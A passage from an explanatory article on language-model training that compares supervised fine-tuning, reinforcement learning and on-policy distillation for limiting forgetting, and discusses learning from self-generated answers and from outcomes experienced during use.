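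Training on suitable records can also limit forgetting. In a small image task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which labels would solve the task with the least change to the model. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning also matched reinforcement learning's balance between learning new skills and keeping old ones. The learner therefore doesn't have to produce the answers itself, but someone has to choose answers close to what it would already write.

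*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that training on a model's own answers reduces forgetting, but only if the answers are recent. Training on correct answers that the model had written before training began still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the training problems, it forgot little or nothing. The severe forgetting is hard to reconcile with the explanation from *RL's Razor*, since the starting model's correct answers are exactly the 75%, 22.5% and 2.5% mixture above. Repeated training on a fixed sample may push the model well past that mixture. The paper also found that distance from the starting model did not always predict forgetting.

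New answers are needed for more than preventing forgetting. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trained models to reason more briefly. When the current model kept generating new answers to train on, its reasoning quickly became shorter and its accuracy held up. Training on a fixed dataset with the same objective shortened the reasoning only slightly and substantially reduced accuracy.

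A model that never tries a method can't learn it from its own answers. *Large Language Model Post-Training* notes that recorded answers from others can introduce ways of reasoning that a model would not reliably reach by itself. In tests by Chen and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 25.2 points at following instructions when it learned from a larger model's answers, compared with 18.4 from reinforcement learning. But its scores on other tasks fell by 27.8 points when it learned from the larger model, compared with 3.4 from reinforcement learning.

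### Own answers and outside feedback

A model learns nothing on average from its own answers unless something sorts or scores them. It already produces each answer as often as its probabilities predict, so training on all of them, right and wrong, doesn't change it in any overall direction. In reinforcement learning, a score provides the direction, and in on-policy distillation, a teacher does. The model's own answers determine only where it gets feedback from the score or teacher.

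Feedback on a model's own answers can come from another model's experience. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how reinforcement learning had changed the probability that a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave each token. They then had a stronger model write its own answers and rewarded it for tokens that had become more likely in the small model. The stronger model received no score for whether its answers were right.

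One 7-billion-parameter model improved from 56.7% to 63.1% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition by learning from how training had changed a small model, although the small model itself scored only 51.3%. Ordinary on-policy distillation from the small model lowered the score to about 50%. The change in the small model therefore contained useful information that was missing from its final behavior. The stronger model still had to write its own answers, but it could use what the small model had learned from being right or wrong.

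Researchers can also adjust other people's answers to fit what the learner would write. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards On-Policy SFT*. They attribute reinforcement learning's advantage mainly to on-policy data, which the model generates itself. Their models generalized better than those trained with two common methods that learn from fixed pairs of better and worse answers.

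An agent that acts in an environment can learn from the consequences even without a reward. *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, a 2025 paper from Meta, describes two ways to do this. Both start from expert demonstrations so that the agent can explore situations deep into a task. In one method, the agent learns to predict the state that follows its own action. In the other, it examines the results of its poorer actions, writes down what went wrong, and trains on these explanations. Neither method needs a reward, so they can help researchers separate the value of seeing outcomes from the value of a reward.

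### Acting during training and acting only in use

A model that never acted during training can still gain experience when people use it, if it can try things and see what happens. Whether this helps depends on how it interprets the results. The clone of the slot-machine expert draws the wrong conclusions from its real wins and losses, while the agents trained on experiments or on beginners' histories can interpret similar results correctly.

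Acting during training changes the model's weights, so it can correct the interpretation itself, as counterfactual teaching and retraining on real outcomes do. Results that a model receives only during use stay in its context and disappear when it ends, unless developers save them for further training. The passive Atari networks played games during tests but did not learn from them, so playing could not correct their estimates.

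A model can also measure its own ability in use, but only where failure does little harm. In the room with the invisible key, it can fail many times safely. On the road between the cliffs, a learner that crashes once in 20 trips has a 60% chance of surviving its first ten, so it may well conclude that it can drive the road safely. In a simulator, it could make thousands of trips before anyone lets it onto the road, and its crash rate would be a good guide as long as the simulated road is as hard to drive as the real one.
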